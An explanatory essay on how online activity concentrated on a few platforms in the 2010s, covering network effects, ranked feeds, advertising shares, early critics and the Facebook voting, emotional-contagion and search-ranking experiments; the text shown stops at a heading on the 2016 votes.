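# The concentration of the internet in the 2010s: its side effects, its critics and what it means for AI

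## What is platform centralisation, and how did it come about?

Platform centralisation is the movement of online activity from many independent sites, linked by open technical standards, to the services of a few companies. A platform is a service that one company runs and other people use to post, sell, advertise or publish under the company's rules. Examples include Facebook, Google's YouTube, Amazon's marketplace and Apple's App Store. During the 2010s, these four American companies came to handle a very large share of the world's online search, social contact, shopping and app distribution. Critics blamed this concentration for unintended harms, including the decline of newspapers, manipulated votes and ethnic violence. There are now similar worries about the few companies that build the leading AI systems.

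### From protocols to platforms

The internet had about 400 million users in 2000 and more than four billion by the late 2010s, according to *Consolidation in the Internet Economy*, a 2019 report by the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open standards. Much of what the early users did ran on protocols, which are public technical standards that let services run by different owners work together. For example, a student with a university email account can write to a customer of any commercial provider because both mail servers follow the same standard. Similarly, anyone could put web pages on a server, and any browser could open them.

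Blogs grew up on this base, along with RSS, a format in which a site lists its newest posts. A reader's program could collect the lists from a hundred blogs and show the posts in date order. Readers chose which sites to follow and could move their list of sites to a different program. Big companies existed then too (Microsoft dominated personal computer software), but none of them stood between most writers and most readers.

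By 2016 a typical user opened an app on a phone instead. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a paper for protocol engineers, Mark Nottingham notes that email and the old newsgroups had many interoperable providers, so users of one could reach users of another. He contrasts them with platforms that a single company operates and that have no interoperable alternative. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, complained in June 2016 of "one search engine, one big social network, one Twitter for microblogging". The Star Tribune quoted him in *Is centralization of the web a bad thing?* (2016), a commentary first published by The Economist.

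Facebook opened to Harvard students in 2004 and to the general public in 2006, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the competition case against the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. It launched News Feed on 5 September 2006, a date that Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, lists among the fifteen that mattered most to news publishers. Until then, users had to visit their friends' profiles to see what was new, according to NBC News' *Can You Even Remember How You Coped Before Facebook's News Feed?* Fortune (2016) reported that one group protesting against the change passed a million members and that about a tenth of users threatened to leave or boycott the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, apologised and added privacy controls, but users still couldn't turn the feeds off, according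 to Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed*. The boycott did little damage, and by the end of 2011 almost 850 million people a month were using Facebook.

Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 and its App Store in 2008, and Google opened a store for Android phones the same year. People had once been able to get software from any website, but now it mostly came through one of these two stores. Advertisers followed users to phones, and American spending on mobile advertising rose from $1.45 billion in 2011 to $31.6 billion in 2015, according to estimates in Pew Research Center's *Digital News Revenue* (2016). Facebook, which had begun on desktop computers, bought the photo app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014.

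### Why users and money collect in a few places

In the opening chapter of Moore and Tambini's *Digital Dominance* (2018), Patrick Barwise and Leo Watkins place these events in a sixty-year pattern. IBM dominated mainframes in the 1960s, and Microsoft and Intel dominated personal computers in the 1980s. A new market starts out crowded, then one or two firms come to dominate it. A larger adjacent market usually overshadows theirs before any direct rival can beat them. Several mutually reinforcing mechanisms produce this pattern.

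The best-known cause of platform centralisation is the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, modelled it in 1974 for a planned video telephone.

Suppose Ana has 100 friends on an old social network and gets one point of value from each. A better rival opens, worth one and a half points per friend, but learning it and rebuilding her profile would take effort worth 10 points. Ten of her friends have opened accounts on it while keeping their old ones. If Ana stays, she has 100 points. If she moves, she gets 15 points from those ten friends, minus 10 for the effort, which leaves 5. Using both would add half a point for each of the ten friends, 5 in all, but would take the same 10 points of effort. So she stays, and her ten friends find the new network empty and return to the old one. If everyone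 had moved together, Ana would have had 140 points. Opening a second account is worthwhile for her only when more than 20 of her friends have one, and abandoning the old network is worthwhile only when at least 74 do.

If the two networks could exchange messages, as mail servers do, Ana could move alone, still reach all 100 friends, and get her 140 points on the first day. Interoperability makes the difference, because the rival's quality is the same in both cases.

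Some new social networks have overcome the problem that people have little reason to join before their friends do. Facebook began inside one university, where a whole circle of friends could join within weeks. Instagram's first app was also a photo editor, so it was of some use to a person who knew nobody on it.

Network effects also occur between different groups. Apps attracted people to the iPhone, which gave developers a reason to write more of them. A new platform has to attract both users and developers at about the same time, and most run out of money before they can.

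Economies of scale also favour large companies. Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. A program that costs $10 million to build costs $1 per user with ten million users and one cent per user with a billion. Data gives large companies another advantage, because a company that watches more people use its product can improve it faster, and the improvement attracts more people. Barwise and Watkins concede that economic theory did not yet fully account for this last effect, so claims about its strength rested more on informed judgement than on measurement.

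Switching costs, the losses a user or business takes by moving to a rival, keep people on a platform once they have joined. An iPhone owner who changes to Android must buy apps again, a Facebook user who leaves loses years of messages, and an Amazon seller who leaves loses the customer ratings that bring in buyers. Default settings have a similar but less noticeable effect. Most people keep the search engine that comes with their browser, even though changing it takes under a minute, so they may never try a rival that is just as good. Google has long paid Apple to be the default search engine on the iPhone.

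Incumbents can also buy the start-ups that get past the early hurdles, which can be worth more to them than to anyone else. In its case against Meta, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, cited Zuckerberg's 2008 remark that "it is better to buy than compete". Zuckerberg denied in court that he had bought Instagram to remove a threat, according to NewsNation's *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*. Facebook also bought WhatsApp, for $22 billion. Virginia Business credits the two purchases with helping Facebook to move onto phones and stay popular with younger people. The FTC, which had let both deals through, sued in 2020 and lost at trial in 2025.

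The last factor is how the companies earn their money. Facebook and Instagram have always been free to use, and they sell advertising, some of which used to pay for newspapers. A challenger cannot undercut a free service, and it has to pay for its own servers until it has enough users to interest advertisers. Advertisers also prefer the company that knows most about its users. Meta auctions each advertising slot in a user's feed and charges less for an ad that the user is likely to find engaging. Better data therefore makes ads more effective and less annoying.

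### What a ranked feed optimises

An RSS reader showed a chronological feed, which lists posts from the sources a person follows, newest first. News Feed became a ranked feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts, usually by predicted engagement. Engagement means measured activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent.

In 2013, Facebook's engineers explained to reporters how its software chose posts for the News Feed. On a median day, about 1,500 posts were available to a user, and the software put about 300 of them in the feed, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. It scored each post by how interested the user was likely to be, based largely on reactions to earlier posts.

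Suppose such a score gives one point for a like and five for a comment. The software estimates that Ana has a 20% chance of liking her cousin's photograph and a 5% chance of commenting on it, which gives 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. For a news article it estimates 30% and 1%, which gives 0.35. The photograph goes on top, although Ana is more likely to "like" the article. If the company lowers the weight of a comment to one, the article goes on top instead. The company therefore determines what Ana sees first by choosing the weights, although nobody there has looked at either post.

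In *Building a Better News Feed for You*, Adam Mosseri (2016), the Facebook executive in charge of the feed, wrote that people shared far more than anyone could read, and that without good ranking they would miss what mattered to them and leave dissatisfied. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre on free speech at Columbia University, companies tune feeds for long sessions, engagement and frequent return visits because these figures represent attention they can sell. Both accounts can be true of the same software. Predicted engagement is often a decent proxy for what people want, since people tend to click on what interests them. It was also never quite the only input. Facebook added a prediction of how long a user would spend reading an article, and began to draw on qualitative feedback about what people wanted to see.

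In the 2010s the feed consisted mainly of posts from friends, which matters for reading older research because the feed has since changed. By January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time on friends' content, and much of the rest went to short videos from strangers.

### What users gained

People had good reasons to move to the large platforms. Running a blog in 2000 meant finding a host and learning some software, while a Facebook account took a few minutes to set up and came with an audience. Search, maps, email and video were free. A small business could reach customers far beyond its town and rely on computing power and security staff that it could never have afforded on its own.

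Spam protection shows how closely the benefits of centralisation are tied to concentration. Email is still an open protocol, and anyone may run a mail server. But as Nottingham explains, defences against spam have grown so complicated that most people and firms leave the job to a specialist. The big specialists then decide whose mail looks suspicious, and a small server that one of them blocks has little recourse. By 2019 a few providers were sending most of the world's email. This happened because users wanted clean inboxes and large providers were good at providing them, though no company had closed the standard or bought up its rivals.

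### How concentrated was it by 2016?

The best figures for 2015 and 2016 are for advertising, because ad spending is recorded. The US figures below come from Pew, which drew on the research firm eMarketer. *Google and Facebook Lead in Digital Ad Revenue* (Nathan Eddy, 2016) reported the worldwide figures, which are eMarketer forecasts for 2016.

| Company | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
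| Google | 55.2% | Search advertising revenue, worldwide, 2016 | Eddy |
| Google | 30.9% | All digital advertising revenue, worldwide, 2016 | Eddy |
| Google, Facebook | 33.3%, 17.7% | Mobile advertising revenue, worldwide, 2016 | Eddy |
| Google, Facebook, Yahoo, Microsoft and Twitter together | 65% | All digital advertising revenue, US, 2015 | Pew Research Center |
| Facebook | 30% | Display advertising revenue (banners, video and the like), US, 2015 | Pew Research Center |
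| Facebook | 1.71 billion | Users, worldwide, 2016 | NBC News |

Google's 55.2% is a share of money, not of searches, and the world total includes China, where Google hardly operates. In most other countries, Google's share of searches was higher than 55.2%.

On the Media's *The Failed Promise of the Internet*, a radio programme from late 2016, put the combined share of online advertising revenue going to Google and Facebook at two-thirds, about what Pew had found for five companies a year earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from how the revenue was counted. Google pays part of its advertising income to the websites and browser makers that send it traffic, so its share is smaller if analysts subtract those payments.

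On the same programme Jason Kint, who ran a trade association of publishers, said Google and Facebook had taken all the growth in American digital advertising in the first half of 2016. For the full year he put their share at 89%. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the online advertising industry's trade body, answered that the ten largest companies accounted for only 69% of the growth, Fortune (2017) reported. Both figures could be true. Of every $100 of net growth, Google and Facebook could have gained $89 while the other eight lost $20 and everyone outside the top ten gained $31. But a company's share of growth is a poor guide to its share of the market, and both trade bodies had an incentive to present figures that suited their members. The revenue shares in the table are safer to rely on.

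There is no comparable percentage for social media, because nobody agrees on which services belong in the market. The FTC counted Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta argued that the market should also include at least TikTok and YouTube, which brings its share below the level of a monopoly. Counting users avoids this dispute but can't show how many of them had alternatives.

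### Four things the word can mean

The percentages above all measure *market share*, which is one company's share of the users or the money. People who complain of centralisation often mean something else. Nottingham defines it broadly, as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" some function of the internet. His definition covers at least three other kinds of power.

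One is *control of what people see*. In openDemocracy's *The present and future of a centralized internet*, Juan Ortiz Freuler describes centralisation as the process by which intermediaries gain gatekeeping power over information circulating on the web. Facebook had that power when it picked 300 posts out of 1,500. A small app with a ranked feed has the same power over its few users. A telephone company can carry every call in a country without having this power, because it doesn't choose the calls.

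*Control of the rules* is the power to decide who may take part and on what terms. Facebook used it in 2006 when it gave users no way to turn off News Feed, and Apple uses it whenever it rejects an app. A less visible case is XMPP, an open protocol that lets users of different chat services message one another. Several of the largest operators that adopted it refused to connect to other services, so their users could message only people on the same service.

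*Control of infrastructure* concerns the layers beneath websites and apps: phone operating systems, rented computing power (the "cloud"), and the networks that carry traffic. In 2016 Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar at Harvard, described two new points of control: smartphones, controlled by Apple and Google, and cloud computing, led by Amazon. A newspaper that doesn't use Facebook may still run its website on Amazon's servers.

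A remedy for one of these can leave the others unchanged. Forcing Facebook to sell Instagram would cut Facebook's market share but not change how either app ranks posts. A law requiring chronological feeds would take away much of the companies' control over what people see, but users would still be on the same platforms, under the same rules.

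## What did critics warn of before the 2016 votes, and on what evidence?

Concern about the platforms became mainstream in 2016, with Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union in June and the American presidential election in November. Lawyers, activists and sociologists had been writing about it since at least 2008. They usually worried less about market share than about who would control what people see and who would set the rules. From 2012 they could also cite a series of large experiments, though these showed less than the critics often concluded from them.

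The early critics were arguing against the optimism of the time. Bickerton's *Culture after Google* places them mostly on the "dissident margins". The publisher Tim O'Reilly had made "Web 2.0" a slogan in 2004, blogs and Wikipedia were booming, and optimists had better stories to tell.

### The optimists' case

The best-known statement of the hopeful view was *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), by the American writer Clay Shirky. Acting as a group used to require an organisation, with staff and a budget. Many people with a shared grievance couldn't pay for one, so they did nothing. The internet let them find one another and agree on a time and place with almost no money or effort. Shirky concluded that many of these groups would now act, and that governments which relied on a disorganised public would have more trouble.

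Egypt seemed to prove him right in 2011, when mass protests brought down President Hosni Mubarak after thirty years in power. Zeynep Tufekci, a Turkish-born sociologist and former programmer, co-wrote a study based on a survey of more than a thousand protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square. More than a quarter had first heard about the protests on Facebook, though most had heard some other way, as Tufekci (2017) reports in *Twitter and Tear Gas*. Twitter users were more likely than others to have come on the first day. Many Egyptians had joined Facebook to keep up with family and friends, and came across politics there as a side effect. But because the survey covers only people who went, it can't show whether the crowd would have formed without Facebook.

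Malcolm Gladwell had already objected in The New Yorker in October 2010 that people take serious risks alongside close friends, while social media mostly connects acquaintances. Tufekci's doubt was about what happens after the first big march. She compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Everest. The climbers ascend quickly, then run into a problem they never learned to handle. Organising used to take months of dull meetings, which taught people to make decisions together. Movements that skipped those meetings could fill a square in days but struggled to change tactics afterwards.

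Shirky's reasoning applies as well to email and blogs as to Facebook, so none of this is yet an argument about centralisation. To make that argument, the critics had to show that it matters who owns the tools.

### Closed devices and closed industries

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, used the term "generativity" in *The Future of the Internet* (2008) for a personal computer's ability to run programs written by anyone. This ability let outsiders invent things that no manufacturer had planned, but it also let in viruses and spam. He reasoned that users would tire of the viruses before they noticed any loss of openness, and would move to "tethered appliances", devices that the maker seals at the factory but can still alter remotely. His main example was the first iPhone, for which outsiders could not write apps.

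From this he predicted that outsiders would invent less and that governments would find control easier, because a court could order a manufacturer to change devices already in people's homes. In 2006, a Texas court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in millions of customers' set-top boxes because the boxes infringed a TiVo patent, though an appeal delayed the order.

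Apple opened the App Store about three months after the book came out, and outside developers soon wrote hundreds of thousands of apps, so the forecast about invention looks too pessimistic. The forecast about control was more accurate, since every one of those apps needed Apple's approval. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, argued at the time that open and closed devices could exist side by side. Many people did keep a laptop that could run any software they chose, but they spent more and more of the day on their phones.

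Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, had a similar worry, which he based on the history of the American telephone, radio, film and television industries in *The Master Switch* (2010). Each industry began with hobbyists and small firms and came under the control of one company or a cartel, often with the government's help, until a new invention or an antitrust case opened it to competition again. Wu called this pattern the Cycle. He argued that the internet would probably follow it if it was an information industry like the others, and he named Apple, Google and the telephone companies as the most likely to take control. To prevent this, he proposed that separate companies make content, run the networks that carry it, and sell the devices on which people receive it.

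Wu generalizes from a handful of industries in one country. Their history is enough to make the closing of the internet a serious possibility, but it doesn't show how soon that would happen or whether the internet's open standards would make it an exception. Wu himself treated that as an open question. He later turned to competition law, where the same history is more useful.

### Filters, states and company rules

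Eli Pariser, a former head of the liberal campaign group MoveOn, noticed that his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed. He had clicked more often on links from liberal friends, and the software had filtered out the conservatives in response. He also asked two friends to search Google for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill. One got news of the spill and the other got information for investors. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he used these cases to argue that ranking software learns from clicks, that people tend to click on what they already like, and that nobody can see what the software has left out. He concluded that each person ends up in a private information world without having chosen it, and predicted that citizens would lose the shared facts that democratic argument needs.

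The evidence for the filter bubble was thin even in 2011, when Jacob Weisberg of Slate asked five people with different politics to run the same searches and found hardly any difference between their results. Researchers have since tested the idea much more thoroughly, but the phrase spread for years before there was much data.

Other writers were more afraid of governments. In 2009, when Iranians protested against a disputed election, the American State Department asked Twitter to delay maintenance so the service would stay up. Evgeny Morozov, a writer born in Belarus, thought this faith in the internet was dangerous. In *The Net Delusion* (2011), he started from the premise that a tool that connects dissidents also records who is connected to whom. Iran's authorities had put photographs of protesters online and asked the public to name them. Morozov concluded that the internet doesn't inherently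 favour freedom and predicted that dictatorships would get good at using it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. His book came out the month Egyptians filled Tahrir Square, which made it look badly timed. By 2017 Tufekci was writing about friends from these movements who were in jail or in exile.

In *Consent of the Networked* (2012), Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN correspondent in Beijing, linked the fear of states to the fear of companies. She described the platforms as privately owned spaces that people use as public ones, as if, in Tufekci's paraphrase, a few corporations owned the street corners and cafés where people gather. The owners make rules for hundreds of millions of people who never voted for them, and governments can pressure them. MacKinnon concluded that users needed protections against companies like those citizens had won against kings. Without them, she expected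 companies to restrict speech or hand over users' data whenever business or a government required it.

Facebook's enforcement of its rules nearly had disastrous consequences for the Egyptian uprising. The uprising's focal point was a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said", named after a young man whom police had tortured and killed. Wael Ghonim ran it under a false name to protect himself and his family. In November 2010, about two months before the page's call for protests on 25 January, Facebook took it down. Activists assumed the government was behind it, but Facebook said it had acted alone because its rules required real names. The page returned after some Facebook employees pressed the company and an Egyptian woman living abroad agreed to put her own name to it, at the risk of never being able to go home.

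Tufekci explains that Facebook checked names only when somebody reported an account. In her surveys, about a fifth of college students used something other than their legal name there, and nothing happened to them. But activists have enemies who will report them. So a rule that applied to everyone was enforced mainly against the politically active, though nobody at Facebook intended this.

The Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink complained in his introduction to the *Unlike Us Reader* (2013), which he edited with Miriam Rasch, that scholars had studied privacy and young people's identities but had hardly asked how economic value flows through "social media monopolies". His premises were that three or four companies owned the spaces where people socialised and offered simplicity in exchange for data. Unlike a link on the open web, a "like" stays inside a closed system. Lovink wanted a public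 infrastructure that neither companies nor states could dominate.

He also made the boldest forecast of the group, and it was wrong. Friendster, MySpace, Bebo, Hyves in the Netherlands and StudiVZ in Germany had all collapsed or shrunk, so he thought that one "masterpiece of software", helped by users' boredom, could bring down Facebook, Twitter or even Google. Facebook had about a billion users when he wrote, and it kept growing. Tufekci, by contrast, argued that MySpace had fallen early, before any company had a large lead, and that a later challenger would face a rival with far more users and years of data about them.

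### "Where is everybody?"

Tufekci (2016) makes the fullest argument of the period in *As the Pirates Become CEOs*, starting with a conversation in Cairo in the spring of 2011 with a man she calls Hani, one of Egypt's first bloggers. His blog was a busy meeting place until the government imprisoned him for insulting Mubarak. She writes that he never asked her to hide his name, but she withheld it because repressive governments run clumsy Google searches and might confuse her views with his.

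Hani came out in November 2010 and started to blog again, but almost nobody responded, and the other Egyptian blogs seemed just as empty. "Where is everybody?" he asked her, then answered, "They're on Facebook," having missed the entire move there. According to Media.am, the number of Egyptian blogs grew between 2005 and 2008, and Facebook became part of Egyptian politics in 2008, when young activists used a Facebook group to call for a strike on 6 April.

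The Iranian blogger Hossein Derakhshan had a similar experience. He went to prison in 2008, and when he came out in 2014 he had no readers, so he moved his writing to Facebook, as Hani's answer suggests. His long, serious posts got few likes and disappeared from people's feeds. He wondered whether Iran would even need to censor the web if Facebook's ranking would bury the work of people like him anyway.

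These are only two men's stories, and any writer who stops publishing for years will lose readers. Hani's remark about the other blogs is better evidence than the state of his own, because those bloggers had not been in prison. The two cases also involve different problems. Hani lost his readers because they had moved, which is a network effect. Derakhshan followed the readers and still couldn't reach them, which he blamed on the ranked feed.

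Tufekci attributed the move to network effects, the convenience of closed platforms and advertising. She stressed that each online ad earns very little, which pushes platforms to grow huge and watch their users closely. Investors considered even Twitter, with its hundreds of millions of users, too small.

Tufekci regards platforms as practising a new kind of gatekeeping, because users' own behaviour helps to decide which posts get attention. A newspaper editor picks stories, whereas a platform mostly sets the terms on which posts compete. American civil rights campaigners in the 1960s planned their actions to reach the television news, and their successors had to tailor theirs to an algorithm they could not see. In August 2014, during the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown, Tufekci's Twitter feed was full of the story, while her Facebook feed was full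 of friends pouring ice water over their heads for charity.

She credited Google with better protection against snooping by most governments and WhatsApp with strong encryption that ordinary people could use, and she did not claim that activists would be better off without the platforms. The migration that emptied Hani's blog had also let activists reach millions of Egyptians who would never have read a blog. But she objected that one company's policies now governed all of it, with no guarantee of free speech or privacy.

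In 2014 she took the argument beyond activism, in an essay and a longer paper on what she called "engineering the public". In the essay, which Carrigan quotes at length in *The politics of facebook*, she writes that broadcast propaganda was always imprecise. A campaign aimed its advertisements at "soccer moms", a category of millions of women with little in common. A platform has enough data to estimate what a particular person fears or wants. People know when a pollster is asking them questions, but "modeling means having answers without making it known you are asking". The platform's owner can also test two versions of a message on random users and keep whichever works better.

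She concluded that power was moving from the public to anyone able to use these tools, including companies, governments and presidential campaigns, and that this might be the biggest such shift of the century so far. She expected control to work more by seduction than by fear, since people won't resist a nudge they don't notice.

The weak step in the argument is from prediction to persuasion. Even if a model correctly predicts that a voter is anxious about crime, an advertisement about crime may not change her vote. Tufekci supported this step with two experiments on Facebook's users, one on voting and one on mood, but neither tested messages tailored to a person's character.

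### From 0.39 points to 340,000 votes

On 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections, Facebook and political scientists from the University of California, San Diego, ran an experiment on every adult in the United States who opened the site. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. About 60 million people, chosen at random, saw a message at the top of their feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of people who had pressed it, and photographs of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the message without the photographs, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

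Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw a message with their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. The message without faces had no effect on turnout.

The published estimate of the direct effect is 60,000 votes. This is less than 0.39% of 60 million, which is 234,000, because the estimate leaves out users whom the researchers could not match to a voting record. Dividing 60,000 by 0.0039 gives a base of about 15 million people, more than the 6.3 million whose records they examined. The researchers therefore seem to have done some scaling up to reach the estimate.

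The estimate also includes 280,000 votes by close friends of people who had seen the message. Close friends were the fifth of a user's friends with whom they interacted most on the site. For each close friend who saw the message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The average user had about ten such friends, so the small effects add up. The total is 340,000 extra votes, or 0.14% of Americans of voting age.

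The direct effect and the effect through friends are both uncertain. The direct effect of 0.39 points has a standard error of 0.17, so its 95% range is roughly 0.06 to 0.72 points, or 9,000 to 111,000 votes. The effect through friends was only a little larger than the biggest effects that the researchers' simulations produced by chance. Still, *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports another significant increase in voting when the experiment was repeated in the 2012 presidential election, even though voters hear so many appeals in a presidential year that one more usually has less effect.

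Ordinary Facebook friends made no measurable difference to whether anyone voted. The message's effect on voting spread only between close friends, who made up about 7% of friendships and probably also met in person. This supports Gladwell's point about acquaintances, although the message with friends' faces still reached 60 million people in a day.

In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, published in The New Republic in June 2014, Zittrain warned that a less scrupulous company could use the prompt to favor a candidate. Facebook had shown it to people at random. If its chief executive preferred one candidate, the company could show the prompt only to that candidate's likely supporters. Nobody outside the company would notice the pattern, because each user sees only their own feed.

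Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Paste's *Digital Gerrymandering and the Dangerous Influence of the Internet on Politics* quotes his definition, in which an intermediary selects information "to meet its agenda rather than to serve its users".

Imagine a state with four million voters on Facebook, two million for each candidate. If everyone sees the prompt and it works as it did in 2010, each side gains 7,800 votes and the result doesn't change. If only one candidate's supporters see it, that candidate gains 7,800 votes and the other gains none. The company would have to guess who supports whom, but Michal Kosinski and colleagues had shown in 2013 that a person's likes were a good guide. If it shows the prompt to two million people and is right about 85% of them, the favoured candidate gains 6,630 votes and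 the rival 1,170, a net gain of 5,460.

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 5,460 votes would have been more than enough to change the result there, but not in a state decided by 100,000. The manipulation works only in very close races, so the company would have to know in advance which races would be close or be willing to manipulate all of them.

Zittrain described something Facebook could do, and he had no evidence that it had ever done it. That doesn't refute him, because his point was that such evidence would be hard to get. Facebook wouldn't have been breaking the law either, according to Quartz's *Five subtle ways Facebook could influence the US presidential election this fall* (2016). The best objection is that Facebook had little motive. For the sake of a few thousand votes, it would have risked losing the trust of half the country if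 one unhappy engineer had leaked what it was doing.

Zittrain sought a remedy between leaving platforms alone and restricting their free speech. The Wilson Quarterly's *Can Facebook Peer Pressure Get People to Vote?* notes that he cited a precedent from 1974, when American regulators acted against subliminal messages on television. He wanted platforms to become "information fiduciaries", obliged, like financial advisers, to put users' interests first. Brookings, a Washington think tank, called this "a big ask" of companies whose success depended on secret algorithms. Zittrain told WBUR, a Boston radio station, in 2014 that he would rather act too early than too late, because people increasingly relied on these intermediaries.

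Facebook denied having any such intention. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said in 2014 that "Facebook can't control emotions and cannot and will not try to control emotions". An article in Common Dreams (2016) quoted her statement in April 2016, seven months before the vote. Its headline was a question to readers who hated Donald Trump about whether they would want Facebook to rig the election against him. The writer worried that the platform might act against Trump.

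### Sad words and happy words

Sandberg used the word "emotions" because of a different experiment, which angered people much more than the voting experiment. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether moods spread between friends. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

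The software withheld some of friends' posts that contained positive words from one set of users, and some that contained negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user. For comparison groups, the software withheld a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

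People who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. The opposite happened to people who saw fewer negative posts. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week on average, so a typical user would have taken about five weeks to write one fewer positive word. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and even an effect of 0.1 would be small.

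Kramer and colleagues had already argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. The arithmetic is correct, but the total adds up barely detectable changes in a great many people, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone was harmed. The study also measured words, not feelings. Software that counts words will find a positive one in "not happy", and a person whose friends sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact.

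Another of its results, which got less attention, was that people who had positive posts removed from their feed wrote 3.3% fewer words in total. This gives a company that depends on engagement a reason to care about the emotional tone of its feed.

Most of the anger was about consent. Facebook hadn't asked the participants, and the researchers relied on the data policy that every user accepts on joining. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal's editor, Inder Verma, accepted in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company had no obligation to follow those rules, but he was concerned that participants may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

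The sociologist Duncan Watts took the other side in an article listed by The Living Library's *Facebook tinkered with users' feeds for a massive psychology experiment*. Its headline said people should stop complaining because this was a golden age for research. Companies test changes on their users all the time, and this time one had published the results. Tufekci thought the daily testing was itself the scandal and that the published study gave only a glimpse of it.

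### How much did the feed hide?

Facebook's researchers also tested Pariser's idea. In a 2015 study in Science, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic tracked news links over six months among 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. They measured how much "cross-cutting" news, shared mostly by people on the other political side, remained after each stage on the way to a reader.

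| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of the news that friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction due to the feed's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Reduction due to users' own choice of what to click | 6% | 17% |

The reductions in the table are relative, so an 8% reduction takes a liberal's 24% down to about 22%. If people had received news from random users, the figures would have been about 45% for liberals and 40% for conservatives, so people's choice of friends filtered out far more opposing news than the software did. This is evidence against the strong version of Pariser's claim, that an algorithm seals people off from the other side. It supports a weak version, because the ranking did remove some opposing news, and among liberals it removed slightly more than their own clicking did.

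Tufekci and other academics objected that Facebook's researchers compared the software with personal choice as though one excused the other. People choose from what the feed has already ranked, and they click most on whatever is near the top. The study also covered only the small minority of users who state their politics on their profile, and they may well differ from everyone else. All three researchers had worked at Facebook, and outsiders could not get the same data to check their findings.

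The study measured what people saw and clicked, so it could not show whether seeing the missing links would have changed anyone's opinions. Neither Pariser nor Facebook had evidence on that in 2015.

### Search order and undecided voters

Researchers outside the companies reported the largest effects. In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments in which they asked 4,556 undecided voters to research an election. The voters used a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which, according to Smithsonian Magazine, showed everyone the same 30 web pages and varied only their order. One group saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring the rival at the top, and a third saw a mixture.

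The first three experiments took place in a San Diego laboratory, according to AcaWiki's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, and the fourth repeated the third online with people from across the United States. All four used the 2010 Australian election so that the American participants would know almost nothing about the candidates. For the fifth, Epstein and Robertson went to India during the 2014 general election and recruited 2,150 people who had not yet voted, Communications of the ACM reports. They divided these voters into three groups and showed each group search results favouring a different one of the three leading candidates, according to Brookings' *Can search results swing an election*.

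Biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some groups, according to the abstract quoted in Discover's *Study shows that internet search engines have the power to swing elections*. Epstein wrote in ProMarket that 99.5% of participants in India showed no awareness of the bias. In the online American experiment 8.6% noticed it, and they moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication from 2024. Those who noticed may have taken the computer's ranking as a sign of merit.

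The 20% applies only to undecided voters who use the search engine. If ten of 100 voters are undecided, and eight of those ten use the search engine and lean four each way, a 20% shift changes the split to 4.8 and 3.2. The favoured candidate gains a lead of 1.6 points among all 100 voters, which would decide many close elections but not one with a comfortable margin.

Epstein and Robertson concluded that Google had the power to rig the 2016 presidential election, as Addady (2015) reported in *Researchers claim that Google could 'rig the 2016 election'*. The Kadoodle experiments support that conclusion only under several assumptions. Participants in the first four experiments knew nothing about the candidates and had one source of information, whereas American voters in 2016 would have two very famous candidates, along with television, friends and a year of advertising. The researchers also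 asked for opinions straight after the search, and an effect that is strong after fifteen minutes may be gone by election day. The Indian experiment is the most useful here because its participants were voters in the middle of a real campaign, but they saw the rankings only once and reported how they intended to vote, not how they voted.

Other experiments have reproduced the basic effect of ranking on opinion many times. But Epstein and Robertson had no evidence that Google had ever biased its results towards a candidate. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search engine, wrote in Politico in August 2015 that the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate people's opinions. Google kept its ranking formula secret, so outsiders had no direct way to check his claim.

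## Did the platforms sway the 2016 votes?

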